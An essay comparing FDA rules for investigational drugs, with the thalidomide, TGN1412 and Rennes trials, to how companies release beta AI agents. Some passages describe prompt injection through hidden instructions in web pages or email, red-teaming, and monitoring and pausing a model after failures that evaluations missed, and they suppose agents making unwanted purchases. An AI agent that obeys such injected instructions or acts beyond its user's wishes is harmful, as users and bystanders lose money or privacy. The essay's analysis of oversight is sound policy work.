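# Investigational medical product rules and the release of beta AI agents

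## How medicine handles unproven products and how AI companies release beta agents

An investigational medical product is a drug, device or biologic (a medicine made from living material, such as a vaccine) that doctors may use in people only for study, because nobody has yet established that it is safe and that it works. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets the conditions for its use. A beta AI agent is unproven software that takes actions on a person's behalf, such as sending email or making purchases. Its maker offers it to users while acknowledging that it is unfinished. With few exceptions, the maker also sets the conditions for its use. Some of the FDA's conditions might suit beta agents and others plainly would not, and telling them apart requires a fairly exact picture of both practices.

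### One drug, from the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company with a compound that lowers blood pressure in rats may not sell it, and may not ship it for use in people until an investigational new drug application (IND) is in effect with the FDA. Legally, the IND is an exemption from the usual requirement of approval before marketing, and it applies only to clinical investigations. That term is broad because the federal rules, published in the eCFR as *Part 312—Investigational New Drug Application*, count every use of a drug in people as an experiment except the use of a marketed drug in medical practice. So the company cannot informally give its pills to a few hundred doctors to see how their patients respond.

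The company is now a sponsor, which makes it legally responsible for the product and its study. Its filing must contain the animal and toxicity results, a description of how it makes the compound, any data from earlier use in people, and a protocol, which is the written plan of the study. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, the protocol sets in advance who qualifies, how many people take part and for how long, what dose they get, and how the researchers will collect and analyze the data.

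A team at the agency that includes a physician, a statistician, a pharmacologist and a chemist then has 30 days to review the filing. If they raise no objection in that time, the IND takes effect and the trial may begin. If they find an unreasonable risk, unqualified investigators or too little information to judge the danger, they can impose a clinical hold, which delays or suspends the study. The FDA describes holds as rare and allows sponsors wide latitude in designing their trials. The agency's drug center received over 3,000 INDs and about 12,300 protocols in 2025, according to the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation*. Permission to start testing a drug is therefore much easier to get than permission to sell it, but every trial under an IND has conditions attached.

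An ethics board, which US law calls an institutional review board (IRB), must approve the study before any participant may receive the drug. The board reviews the study independently of the FDA, and its purpose is to protect participants' rights, safety and well-being. The FDA looks at participants' safety and rights in every phase and, from phase 2 onward, also at whether the study is scientifically good enough to answer its question. Each participant must also give informed consent, a requirement that entered US drug law after the thalidomide disaster.

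Testing in people then runs through three phases, which may overlap. The participant counts in the table come from the eCFR, and the pass rates come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, an analysis of industry data for 2014 to 2023.

| Stage | People | Question | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Generally 20 to 80, often healthy volunteers | What does the drug do in the body, and what happens as the dose rises? | 47% |
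| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work against this disease, and what are the common short-term side effects? | 28% |
| Phase 3 | Several hundred to several thousand patients | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 55% |
| Marketing application | None | Do the results justify sale? | 92% |

For the blood pressure pill, phase 1 would give increasing doses to a few dozen healthy people, with the starting dose based on animal data. These participants have nothing to gain medically. (Cancer drugs are an exception, because their phase 1 participants are patients with that cancer.) Phase 2 would test the pill in people with high blood pressure, and phase 3 in many more of them, usually for one to four years. Phase 3 supplies most of the safety data because rare side effects are more likely to appear in larger trials. If a side effect occurs in one person in 1,000, the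 chance of it appearing at least once is about 8% in a trial with 80 participants and about 95% in a trial with 3,000.

While a trial runs, the sponsor has to keep the FDA informed. It has 15 calendar days to report any serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, or 7 if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. It must normally file changes to the protocol before putting them into effect. Once a year it sends a progress report that lists the participants who died and those who dropped out after an adverse experience. In many trials a committee of independent experts also reviews the results as they accumulate.

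The rules also restrict how a sponsor can promote and sell a drug during a trial. The drug's package must carry a warning that federal law limits it to investigational use. The sponsor may not promote the drug as safe or effective, sell it commercially, test market it, or prolong the trial once it has enough data to apply for approval. It can charge participants only with the FDA's written authorization, which requires showing that the drug's cost is extraordinary and that the trial could not go ahead without charging. Even then, the eCFR limits the price to the direct costs of making the drug available. A company with a popular but unapproved drug thus has a strong financial reason to finish its trials.

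If the phase 3 results are good, the sponsor files a marketing application, and if the agency approves it, the drug can be sold in the ordinary way. After approval, phase 4 trials follow several thousand patients as part of the agency's monitoring of drugs on the market.

### How often promising drugs fail

Multiplying the four pass rates in the table gives 6.7%, so about one in fifteen programs that enter phase 1 ends in an approved product. The others had all looked good enough in the laboratory for someone to pay for a human trial, which is the practical reason to presume that a promising candidate is unproven.

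In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* reports the same 6.7%, down from 7.9% three years earlier, but it counts 10,954 pairings of a drug with a disease. A drug that fails against one disease and succeeds against another counts as one failure and one success, so the share of drugs approved for at least one disease is higher. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, give 10% as the usual industry benchmark and criticize the methods behind earlier estimates. Failure is the normal outcome by any of these measures, but the decline may have stopped, since IQVIA (2026), a health data company, found that success rates held steady in 2025.

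A drug can fail without injuring anyone. The failure rate is highest in phase 2, when researchers first seriously test whether the drug works, and a program can also end because its owner runs out of money. The figure also covers only drugs, so it is not evidence of how often beta agents turn out badly. Anyone who wants to apply the medical presumption to software needs a separate argument.

### Devices, and patients outside a trial

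Medical devices follow a parallel route, the investigational device exemption (IDE), which matches the amount of review to the risk. The FDA's *IDE Approval Process* separates significant-risk devices, such as pacemakers and orthopedic implants, from nonsignificant-risk ones, such as most daily-wear contact lenses. A study of a significant-risk device needs approval from both the FDA and an ethics board. A nonsignificant-risk study needs only the board's approval, and the sponsor files nothing with the FDA unless the board finds the risk significant, in which case the sponsor must report that finding within five working days. Device makers can also test a product in a small number of people before its design is final, through an early feasibility study, and use the results to guide changes. The FDA's *Early Feasibility Studies (EFS) Program* can accept less laboratory data at the start if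 the study includes precautions in the clinic, and it offers quick ways to modify both device and protocol. The reasoning, according to Endovascular Today's *The FDA EFS Program*, is that for some new devices even exhaustive laboratory testing would not give developers the information they need. Software makers say much the same about their own products, and a device that changes between patients resembles an AI agent more closely than a pill of fixed composition does.

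The FDA's expanded access, sometimes called compassionate use, lets doctors use an investigational product to treat patients who cannot wait for a trial or do not qualify for one. The FDA's *Expanded Access* lists five conditions. The patient must have a serious or immediately life-threatening disease, have no comparable or satisfactory alternative, and be unable to join a trial. The potential benefit must justify the risk. The treatment must also not interfere with trials that could support the product's approval, since a trial might never be completed if everyone could get the drug outside it.

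The FDA allows expanded access for a single patient, for an intermediate-size group, or for a large population when the drug is in its final trials or awaiting approval. Most of the protections of a trial still apply, according to *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use*, a presentation by FDA policy analyst Atasi Poddar. Patients must normally give informed consent, and an ethics board must approve the treatment beforehand. In an emergency the FDA can authorize treatment by telephone, and the doctor then has five working days to notify the board and fifteen to send the paperwork.

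The FDA seldom refuses expanded access requests. In fiscal year 2016 its drug center approved 99.4% of 1,554 requests, according to RAPS's *FDA Approved Nearly All Expanded Access Requests*. The approval rate is a poor measure of how many patients got the drugs they asked for, because the FDA cannot compel a company to supply its drug and may never receive a request for a patient whom the company turns down.

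### How an agent reaches the public

An AI agent's mistakes can have more direct consequences than a chatbot's. A chatbot asked about flights produces a list, which the user can ignore. An agent with access to a browser and a credit card can book the flight, and if it books the wrong one, the user may lose the money. Mistakes can also harm people who neither use the product nor agreed to its use, such as a colleague who receives a confidential email the user never meant to send.

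Companies usually release such a system in stages, though the order varies and some companies skip or merge stages. They start with internal testing, in which engineers run the model through evaluations (sets of scored test tasks) and employees may try it in their own work. Next, the company often invites outside red-teamers to try to make the system misbehave, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent will read. The company chooses the red-teamers, how much access they get, and what to do about their findings.

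OpenAI's statement of principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*, describes this stage from the developer's perspective. The company runs evaluations throughout training and deployment, uses external red-teaming, and sets release criteria in its Preparedness Framework, a policy it wrote itself. The framework is designed to be revised so that it does not lock in obsolete methods. This is sensible in such a fast-moving field, but it also allows the company to change the criteria it has to meet.

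A limited release follows, often called a "research preview". It may go to people on a waiting list, one tier of paying subscribers or invited testers. A "beta" is typically open to more people. The last step is general availability, when the company offers the agent to its customers as a regular product. None of these terms has a fixed legal meaning. One company's preview may have been tested more than another's finished product, and an agent can stay in beta for as long as its maker likes. Although ordinary consumer law still applies to its claims, the maker may advertise the beta, charge full price for it, and use it to find out whether people will pay. A drug sponsor who did any of these things with an investigational product would break the IND rules or need special permission.

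At each step, the company normally decides whether to continue. Outsiders can advise it and red-teamers can embarrass it, but neither can stop it the way the FDA can by imposing a clinical hold or an ethics board can by refusing approval.

### The case for early release

AI companies have a reason besides revenue for releasing unfinished systems, and OpenAI has explained it. OpenAI says it once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, developers learn little from the systems that precede AGI, and the safe course is to treat each of them with outsized caution. OpenAI says this is why it at first withheld its early language model GPT-2. It now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems. In that case, it argues, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because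 developers learn how to make each new system safe by studying the one that people already use. It calls the resulting policy "iterative deployment". The stated aims are to learn about safety and misuse, to "give society time to adapt to changes", and to let people have the benefits of AI.

Much of this reasoning also supports clinical trials. Drug regulators agree that laboratory work cannot replace experience with people, which is why phase 1 trials exist. But they also believe that the first people exposed should be few and well informed, and that an outside board should approve each study. OpenAI's statement does not include similar recommendations for ordinary releases. It mentions constrained environments and trusted users mainly as options for future models whose risks might otherwise be unacceptable.

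Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected to the statement when it was new. Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025) reported his argument that the statement subtly tips the company toward releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His complaint is about the burden of proof, which the IND rules place on the sponsor. The FDA can stop a trial merely because the filing has too little information to assess the risk.

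OpenAI's later statement, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), comes closer to the medical pattern. It describes a model that can work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI first gave the model to a limited group inside the company, under monitoring, and saw failures that its existing evaluations had not captured. It paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. The company concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", so testing before release must be combined with close monitoring and the ability to pause or return to an earlier version.

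The episode is good evidence that use reveals faults that tests miss. It is weaker evidence for releasing unfinished agents to the public early, since these faults were found while access was still internal. If anything, it supports starting with limited access. OpenAI also decided alone when to pause and whether the fixes were good enough to resume, which a sponsor does not do in a drug trial.

Four mechanisms in the medical system have at least rough counterparts in AI releases and are worth comparing case by case. Consent concerns what people know and agree to before they use an unproven product. Population restrictions limit who may use it, and how many people, at a given stage. Monitoring means watching for harm during use, with a duty to report it to someone who can act. Withdrawal triggers are findings that oblige a sponsor or company to stop, and they are most binding when written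 down before anyone is exposed to the product.

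## Thalidomide in the United States: mass distribution under the name of a trial

Thalidomide, the drug that led to the US consent requirement, was a sedative that the West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling in 1957. It was sold in 46 countries, in some places without a prescription, and some doctors recommended it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* attributes birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide to the drug. Many of them had shortened or missing arms and legs.

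Nearly 20,000 Americans got thalidomide from their doctors because the drug was officially under investigation, although Americans usually hear that their country escaped it. Frances Kelsey, a new medical reviewer at the FDA, kept it out of American pharmacies by refusing to approve it, and President Kennedy gave her a medal for her refusal.

### How the pills reached patients

The William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied in September 1960 to sell thalidomide under the name Kevadon. The law then required proof of safety but not of effectiveness, and approval became automatic if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days. Kelsey and two colleagues objected, and kept objecting as Merrell resubmitted the application. The clinical evidence consisted of about thirty doctors' reports. Kelsey recalled in a memoir published by the FDA that many of them were "more testimonials than scientific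 studies".

Meanwhile, Merrell could give the drug away without the agency's permission. On The Diane Rehm Show's *Thalidomide and FDA* (2010), the journalist Gardiner Harris said that companies at the time tested drugs by sending an experimental compound to doctors around the country and asking them to try it on their patients and report how it worked. Merrell used its sales force to do this. Most of the doctors joined after September 1960, when the company expected quick approval. In a transcript from the FDA (1997), Kelsey told a conference that the message to these doctors was, in essence, not to worry about recording results but to see whether they wanted to use the drug. Merrell hoped to have it on the market by Christmas, which it considered the best season for sedatives.

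An FDA memo of October 1962, which drew on the manual Merrell had given its salesmen, described the program as a "sample promotion scheme rather than a bonafide investigational program". The survivors' account *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US* quotes the memo.

Merrell's application named 37 doctors. Time's *The Thalidomide Disaster* reports that by the summer of 1962 the company had raised its count of recipients from about 100 to 1,231. A book on the case, quoted in HuffPost's *When Mad Men Met a Sedative*, gives totals of 1,267 doctors and 2,528,412 tablets, or about 2,000 tablets per doctor. The containers carried only directions for use. When the FDA later questioned the doctors, it learned that many patients had never heard that the drug was experimental and that the doctors did not quite understand its status.

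### Wide use, little knowledge

A controlled study of thalidomide was feasible. Lasagna (1960) compared two doses with a placebo in patients on the wards of Johns Hopkins Hospital, and Merrell paid part of the cost. Unlike that study, Merrell's larger program could not show even whether the drug helped people sleep, because its doctors had no common plan, no comparison group and no duty to keep records.

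The trial did no better on safety. Doctors in Germany had asked Grünenthal as early as 1959 about peripheral neuritis, a painful and sometimes permanent nerve condition. Kelsey learned of it in February 1961, from a letter in a British medical journal. She asked Merrell to question its American investigators, but only those who had kept patients on the drug for about four months, so the company sent her a short list. The FDA still did not know that a thousand other doctors had the pills.

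The neuritis led Kelsey to ask what the drug might do to a fetus over months of exposure. Merrell had no adequate data. Its representative replied that so many people had used thalidomide that any problem would already have come to light. But nobody was following those people and recording what happened to them, so the absence of reports was very weak evidence that the drug was safe.

The same false reassurance misled H. Weicker, a pediatrician in Bonn who had noticed a rise in limb defects. He wrote to American centers to ask whether they had seen one too. He believed thalidomide was on sale in the United States, because promotional material described it as widely used in North America. Kelsey recalled in her FDA memoir that only Cincinnati, Merrell's home city, reported some cases. Weicker reasoned that a drug on general sale would have caused many more, and ruled thalidomide out. With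 a list of who had received the pills, he might have read the Cincinnati cases as evidence against the drug.

### Getting the pills back

On November 30, 1961, Merrell told the FDA that Grünenthal was withdrawing thalidomide in Germany. Five days later Merrell began warning American doctors, but only the 37 named in its application, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*. The other doctors heard nothing until late February or March.

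The FDA assumed that its list of 37 doctors was complete. It grew suspicious when the wording of Merrell's letters changed. In April 1962 it asked for a complete list and received more than 1,000 names. The public learned of the danger from the *Washington Post* in July. FDA inspectors then set out to interview every doctor on the list. Many were on vacation, and others denied having given out the drug or refused to talk, as The New York Times' *The Story of Thalidomide in the U.S., Told Through Documents* (2020) recounts. More than a third of the doctors interviewed had not tried to contact their patients, and some no longer knew who those patients were.

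The list also didn't include everyone who had the pills, because doctors had passed them to colleagues and relatives. In one case the FDA concluded that thalidomide had harmed a child but dropped the case because the doctor had prescribed the drug to the mother's father, who gave it to her.

By late August 1962 the FDA had counted nearly 20,000 patients given thalidomide, including 3,760 women of childbearing age, of whom 624 had been pregnant, according to Scientific American's *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us*. Tantibanchachai gives a lower figure of at least 207 pregnant patients. The FDA's official count of affected American births is 17, and in about half of these the mother had obtained the drug abroad.

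The count of seventeen is probably too low. Five babies with similar limb defects were born at a single Cincinnati hospital in 1962, and one of the mothers remembered only taking pills from her doctor that she thought were vitamins. Jennifer Vanderbes, who wrote a book on the American cases, estimates in Scientific American's *Wonder Drug Explores Thalidomide’s Secret History and Harms in the U.S* that the drug injured a couple of hundred people in the country. Her figure is an informed guess based partly on a comparison with Canada, and nobody can check it without prescription records. The missing records also weakened the survivors' legal position, since few can prove what their mothers took.

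In 1963, the FDA referred Merrell's parent company, Richardson-Merrell, to the Justice Department for 24 alleged violations, including marketing an unapproved drug and claiming that it was safe. The department declined to prosecute. In its letter, it wrongly said that the company's drug had led to only one malformed birth in the country.

### The rules of 1962 and 1963

Congress had been arguing over a drug reform bill for years. After the thalidomide story broke, it passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously in October 1962, and the FDA issued detailed rules on investigational drugs in 1963. The amendments are best known for requiring proof that a drug works before it goes on sale. The changes to testing correspond closely to what had gone wrong at Merrell. They are listed in the table, which is based on Kelsey's memoir and Tantibanchachai.

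| Failure in the thalidomide case | New requirement |
|---|---|
| Merrell could start giving out the drug without telling the FDA | The company files its chemistry, animal results and study plans before the first human test |
| Doctors had no common plan | The filing includes an outline of the study and the type of patients in it (the protocol) |
| Salesmen signed up any willing doctor | The FDA receives the names and qualifications of all investigators, including later additions |
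| Nobody could say who had the pills | Investigators sign a commitment to record the drug they receive and the people they give it to |
| News of nerve damage came from a foreign journal | The company tells the FDA immediately about alarming side effects |
| Patients did not know the drug was experimental | Investigators obtain patients' consent, with some exceptions |

Senator Jacob Javits of New York added the consent requirement late in the legislative process. At a hearing in August 1962, he asked FDA commissioner George Larrick whether a patient could receive a highly experimental drug without agreeing to it. Larrick replied, "That is up to the doctor, what he does with his patient."

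A few years after the new rules were introduced, companies distributed another drug, dimethyl sulfoxide (DMSO), to large numbers of doctors, and the FDA again learned afterwards who had received it. The agency came to rely on inspections to enforce the rules, and found poor records and some falsified ones. By the end of 1990 it had listed 71 investigators as ineligible to receive investigational drugs.

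Critics blamed the amendments for slowing drug development and raising prices. Approvals of new single-drug products fell from an average of 46.2 a year before the amendments to 15.7 a year in the decade after. These figures do not show how many of the missing drugs would have been useful. They also do not separate the effect of having to prove effectiveness, the critics' main target, from that of the much smaller burden of filing a plan and keeping records.

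### Consent under today's rules

The current consent rules are in the eCFR's *Informed Consent of Human Subjects*. Section 50.20 forbids an investigator to enroll anyone without legally effective consent, apart from exceptions for certain emergencies and some minimal-risk research. The person must have enough time to decide, under conditions that minimize pressure, and must get the information in understandable language. Section 50.25 lists eight things that every participant must learn:

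- that the study is research, with its purpose, expected length and procedures, and which of the procedures are experimental;
- the reasonably foreseeable risks and discomforts;
- the benefits that the participant or others may reasonably expect;
- any other treatments that might be better for the participant;
- how far the records will stay confidential, and that the FDA may inspect them;
- whether compensation and treatment are available in case of injury, if the study involves more than minimal risk;
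- whom to contact with questions or after an injury;
- that taking part is voluntary, and that refusing or leaving carries no penalty.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) also requires the investigator, where appropriate, to tell participants about any extra costs, warn them that the treatment may involve unforeseeable risks to an embryo or fetus, and promise to pass on significant new findings that might change their minds about continuing. Under the last requirement, Merrell's patients would have been entitled to hear about the nerve damage in 1961.

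Section 50.20 also prohibits consent forms from making participants waive their legal rights, or appear to, and from releasing the sponsor or investigator from liability for negligence. Signing the form therefore records that a participant accepted the study's known risks, but the participant can still sue if the sponsor ran it carelessly. No general US rule applies these requirements to the terms of use for an AI beta.

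### Limits on promotion and charging

Section 312.7 of the investigational drug rules bars the sponsor, the investigators and anyone acting for them from promoting an investigational drug as safe or effective. It expressly allows the exchange of scientific findings, including in the popular press. Under this rule, Merrell could still have publicized the results of the Johns Hopkins study, but it could not have sent salesmen to assure doctors that thalidomide was safe. The accompanying ban on test marketing would have covered most of the rest of Merrell's program.

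Merrell gave its samples away, so the limits on charging in section 312.8 address a different problem. To charge for its own drug in a trial, a sponsor must have some evidence that the drug could offer a significant advantage over existing products, and must show that the trial's data are essential for approval and that the drug's cost is extraordinary. The price may not include research and development costs. To charge for treatment outside a trial, the sponsor must give the FDA reasonable assurance that charging will not interfere with developing the drug for approval.

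### What consent would have missed

If Merrell's doctors had asked every patient for informed consent, some women would have declined an experimental sleeping pill, especially if told that nobody knew its effects in pregnancy. Others would at least have known what they had taken and recognized its name in the newspapers in 1962. But the doctors could not have warned them about limb defects, because nobody had yet connected those defects with the drug. A mother also could not consent on behalf of her child, who bore the worst of the harm.

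The injury was unusually hard to detect. Thalidomide damaged the fetus at doses that had no noticeable effect on the mother, except perhaps some drowsiness. According to the FDA transcript, a speaker at the 1997 conference explained that the fetus is extremely sensitive to the drug from about day 35 to day 50 after the woman's last menstrual period. Merrell's only study in pregnant women tested the drug late in pregnancy, so it would have revealed nothing about limb defects even with perfect consent and careful records.

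The German pediatrician Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to birth defects in November 1961. He sent questionnaires to the parents and doctors of injured children, and about 20% of the mothers reported taking the drug during pregnancy. When he asked all the parents specifically about thalidomide, the figure rose to half. Merrell could have looked for the same pattern in the United States if its doctors had recorded which pregnant women took the drug, and when, and followed them until they gave birth.

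## The TGN1412 trial: exposing the first people one at a time

In March 2006, a drug trial in London had most of what Merrell's thalidomide program lacked, including a written protocol, approval from a regulator and an ethics board, and volunteers who knew the drug was experimental. Within a day, all six men who received the drug were in intensive care. Regulators found that the trial staff had followed the protocol, which allowed them to dose all six men before the first had time to fall ill.

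### The drug and its starting dose

TGN1412 was a monoclonal antibody, a protein made to attach to one particular molecule. Its German developer, TeGenero, hoped to use it to treat leukemia and autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. The antibody attached to CD28, a receptor on T cells, which are white blood cells that direct much of the immune response. T cells normally need a signal through their main receptor to become active, but TGN1412 could activate them through CD28 alone.

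Although TGN1412 stimulates the immune system, TeGenero intended it to treat diseases in which that system attacks the body. In rodents, the antibody had mainly boosted regulatory T cells, which restrain other immune cells, and TeGenero expected the same in people.

The company based the first human dose on tests in monkeys, which had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight every week for four weeks, according to the review *TGN1412*. That dose became the "no observed adverse effect level" (NOAEL), the highest dose at which researchers see no harm in animals. The volunteers would get 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, 500 times less.

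### The morning of March 13

Eight healthy men took part, six on the drug and two on a placebo. Parexel, a contract research company, ran the trial in space it leased at Northwick Park Hospital. The infusions lasted three to six minutes and started ten minutes apart. The first man received the drug at 8:00 and the sixth at 9:00, according to a timetable in the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007).

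*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) is a case report by the hospital doctors who later treated the men. It reports that the severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after infusion, with a median of 60. The first man was therefore unlikely to complain before 8:50, and by then four others had received the drug or were receiving it. The sixth man's infusion began ten minutes later.

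Back pain, nausea and fever followed, and after about four hours the men's blood pressure fell. They were having a cytokine storm, in which immune cells release large amounts of inflammatory proteins into the blood. The median level of one of these proteins had risen from 2.8 to 1,760 picograms per milliliter within the first hour. A fast blood test would have shown the rise, but the protocol required samples to be sent to an outside laboratory, and the Royal Statistical Society notes that the cytokine results may not have been available that day.

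Twelve hours after his infusion, one man could not get enough oxygen even when given extra, and doctors put him on a ventilator. Fearing that the others would deteriorate as quickly, they moved all of them to intensive care about four hours later. All six had lung damage, failing kidneys and abnormal blood clotting. They received dialysis, high doses of steroids and an antibody that blocks another T cell receptor. A second man needed a ventilator.

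All six survived, after 4 to 21 days in intensive care. The most seriously ill man had patches of dead tissue on his fingers and all his toes. Five had trouble concentrating and finding words in the following weeks.

### Why the tests missed the danger

The UK government appointed an expert group under Gordon Duff to investigate. The group's final report, quoted in Science|Business' *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial* (2007), concluded that the laboratory and animal studies had met the regulations but "did not predict a safe dose for use in humans".

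Monkeys have CD28 too, but they differ from humans in which effector memory T cells carry it. These cells have responded to a threat before and react quickly to a new one. *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of methods for predicting doses, attributes the failure to this difference. NIBSC, the British laboratory that investigated the reaction, concluded that monkey studies would never have predicted it. Testing more monkeys would therefore only have added to the false confidence.

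The rodent studies misled TeGenero about which cells the antibody would affect. In those studies, it favored regulatory T cells, which was surprising because most T cells carry CD28. The Royal Statistical Society suggests that the failure to investigate this result may be the root cause of the disaster.

Tests on human cells could have revealed the danger, but only if they presented the antibody in the right way. After the trial, researchers fixed TGN1412 in place and exposed human white blood cells to it. The cells multiplied and released large amounts of cytokines, according to *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412*. Other cells in the body can hold an antibody by its stem, and *Living in LALA land*, a review of antibody design, says researchers seem to have underestimated the importance of this.

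These errors made the starting dose far too high. Dividing the monkey dose by 500 gives a wide safety margin only if monkeys and people react to the drug in similar ways. *Safety of biologics, lessons learnt from TGN1412* (2009) reports that the volunteers received a dose close to the one that stimulates the immune system most.

In November 2005 the UK's Academy of Medical Sciences had already warned that a drug can be so selective for its human target that it has little effect in the animals used for safety tests. It said this was true of most monoclonal antibodies.

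### Why nobody questioned the schedule

According to the Royal Statistical Society, the medical assessor at the UK drug regulator, the MHRA, did not ask about the interval between dosing one volunteer and the next. The ethics committee asked about the high payments, screening for tuberculosis and HIV, and the overly technical information sheet, but not about dosing eight men within two hours. The committee had received a letter on TeGenero's notepaper that described the risk of a cytokine reaction as low but not zero and promised close monitoring. The information sheet told volunteers that the doses would be staggered "for practical reasons".

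An MHRA spokesperson later defended the schedule in The BMJ's *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design*, calling it reasonable because the dose was much lower than those used in animals. But the main purpose of waiting between participants is to protect people in case the dose is wrong. The MHRA didn't require a wait because it was confident in the dose, so both safeguards failed when the dose turned out to be wrong.

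The drug made five more men ill after the first because the schedule had them dosed before staff could see how he reacted. If staff had waited two hours, they would probably have noticed his headache, though they might have dismissed it. If they had waited until the afternoon, they would have seen his fever and falling blood pressure, and it is hard to imagine anyone giving the drug to a second man.

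### The European rules

The Duff group recommended that similar trials give the first dose to one person and allow enough time for reactions to develop before dosing anyone else. The European Medicines Agency's guideline on first trials in people took effect in September 2007. An earlier draft had applied only to "high-risk" products. The agency dropped that category from the final version and told sponsors to identify and plan for each product's risks, as PharmaTimes' *Final FIH trial guideline drops controversial high-risk definition* reported.

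The current version is the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017). It describes a second way to choose a starting dose, using the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), the lowest dose expected to have any effect in people. Researchers estimate it partly from how the drug binds to human cells, so they rely less on animal results. The guideline does not require a MABEL dose in every trial, but the case for using one is stronger the less certain it is that the animal results apply to people. Healthy volunteers should normally start below the dose expected to produce the drug's intended effect.

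One person then receives the drug before the rest of the group, a practice called sentinel dosing. A second person may receive a placebo at the same time. The researchers watch for reactions and review the data before dosing anyone else. How long they wait depends on how the drug behaves in the body and how much is still unknown. A sponsor can skip this step if it has a clear scientific reason, but the guideline does not allow the sponsor to compromise safety for speed or logistics.

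The protocol must also limit dose escalation, the practice of giving each new group a higher dose than the last. It sets the maximum dose increase, number of groups and exposure. The researchers review each group's results before starting the next group. They can extend the review if the results are worrying, but shortening it requires a formal amendment to the protocol.

Stopping rules for healthy volunteers must include at least two triggers. Dosing stops immediately if one person has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or if two people in the same group have severe reactions that do not meet the legal definition of "serious". Researchers may not repeat a dose that triggered a rule for halting dose increases.

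### What the Rennes trial exposed

The rules before 2017 concentrated on single doses, according to *Safety of healthy subjects in first-in-human multiple-dose studies*. In January 2016, six volunteers went to the hospital after taking repeated doses of a drug in a trial in Rennes, France. One died and four suffered brain damage, according to Medical Xpress' *Experts blame 'toxic' drug for deadly French medical trial* (2016). The official report's lead author said the rules "generally seem to have been respected".

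The Portuguese company Bial had developed the drug, BIA 10-2474, mainly for nerve pain. It blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. Companies had tested other FAAH blockers in people, but this one was unusual. ANSM's *Rapport du Comité Scientifique Spécialisé Temporaire* (2016), by an expert committee that the French medicines agency set up, found that BIA 10-2474 needed about 240 times the concentration of a Pfizer compound to block half of the enzyme's activity. It also began to block other enzymes at 50 to 100 times the concentration that blocked FAAH, compared with roughly 14,000 times for Pfizer's compound. Its effect rose from none to nearly complete within a narrow range of concentrations.

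The committee did not establish exactly how the drug caused the injuries. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that the committee blamed, among other things, repeated doses far above those needed to block FAAH completely and a probable build-up of the drug in the brain. If so, dosing one volunteer first and watching for a few hours would have revealed little, because the danger arose only after several doses.

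The 2017 revision extended the guideline to repeated dosing. Each group that takes repeated doses should now have its own sentinel, and the protocol must limit how long dosing lasts. When setting the maximum exposure, the sponsor should consider the point at which the drug fully blocks its target and more of it would bring no further benefit. If the drug blocks an enzyme, monitoring should continue until the enzyme has recovered. Reviews must also be cumulative. For example, if researchers raised the dose after 48 hours of observation and someone in the earlier group fell ill on the seventh day, they would have to consider that illness before raising the dose again.

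### Matching the number exposed to the delay

The two trials suggest that the longer a harm takes to appear, the fewer people a trial should expose in the meantime. If the harm affects everyone and appears *T* minutes after a dose, a trial that doses one person every *d* minutes will have dosed about 1 + *T*/*d* people by the first warning. For TGN1412 that is 1 + 60/10, or seven people, which matches the timetable (six men on the drug and one on a placebo). With a gap of four hours between volunteers, the number is about one.

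With thalidomide, more than seven months passed between the sensitive weeks of pregnancy and the birth. A trial that waited that long after each patient would never have finished, but until the first births, Merrell could have limited how many women of childbearing age took the drug.

A single sentinel also gives poor protection against harms that affect only some people. TGN1412 injured everyone who received it, but a drug that injures one person in ten will usually not harm the first volunteer. Trials therefore have to move from one person to larger groups and wait after each step.

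### Delayed failures in software

Some failures of AI agents are obvious at once. If an agent deletes the wrong folder, the user may notice within minutes, and a short trial with a few people would catch the fault if it is common. A company can also switch off every copy of an agent, whereas doctors could not remove TGN1412 from the volunteers' blood.

Other failures take weeks to surface. Suppose an agent sometimes signs users up for a subscription they did not want, and they discover it on their next monthly statement. If the company admits 1,000 new users a day, about 30,000 people will have been exposed before the first complaints arrive. The company could admit users more slowly, or it could check the agent's purchases daily and find the problem sooner. Better monitoring makes faster expansion safer because it shortens the delay. In London, a rapid cytokine test could have alerted the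 staff within an hour. Because an update to the agent may introduce new faults, the company has to restart the wait after each update.

Waiting works least well against deliberate attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or email. The first injury then depends on when someone decides to attack. Anthropic's first pilot of its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, had 1,000 users. Criminals may ignore an agent with so few users and become interested once it has a million. A month without incidents in a small pilot is therefore weak evidence that the agent is secure, and the company has to pay people to attack it before admitting more users.

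## Elevidys: stopping a gene therapy that is already in use

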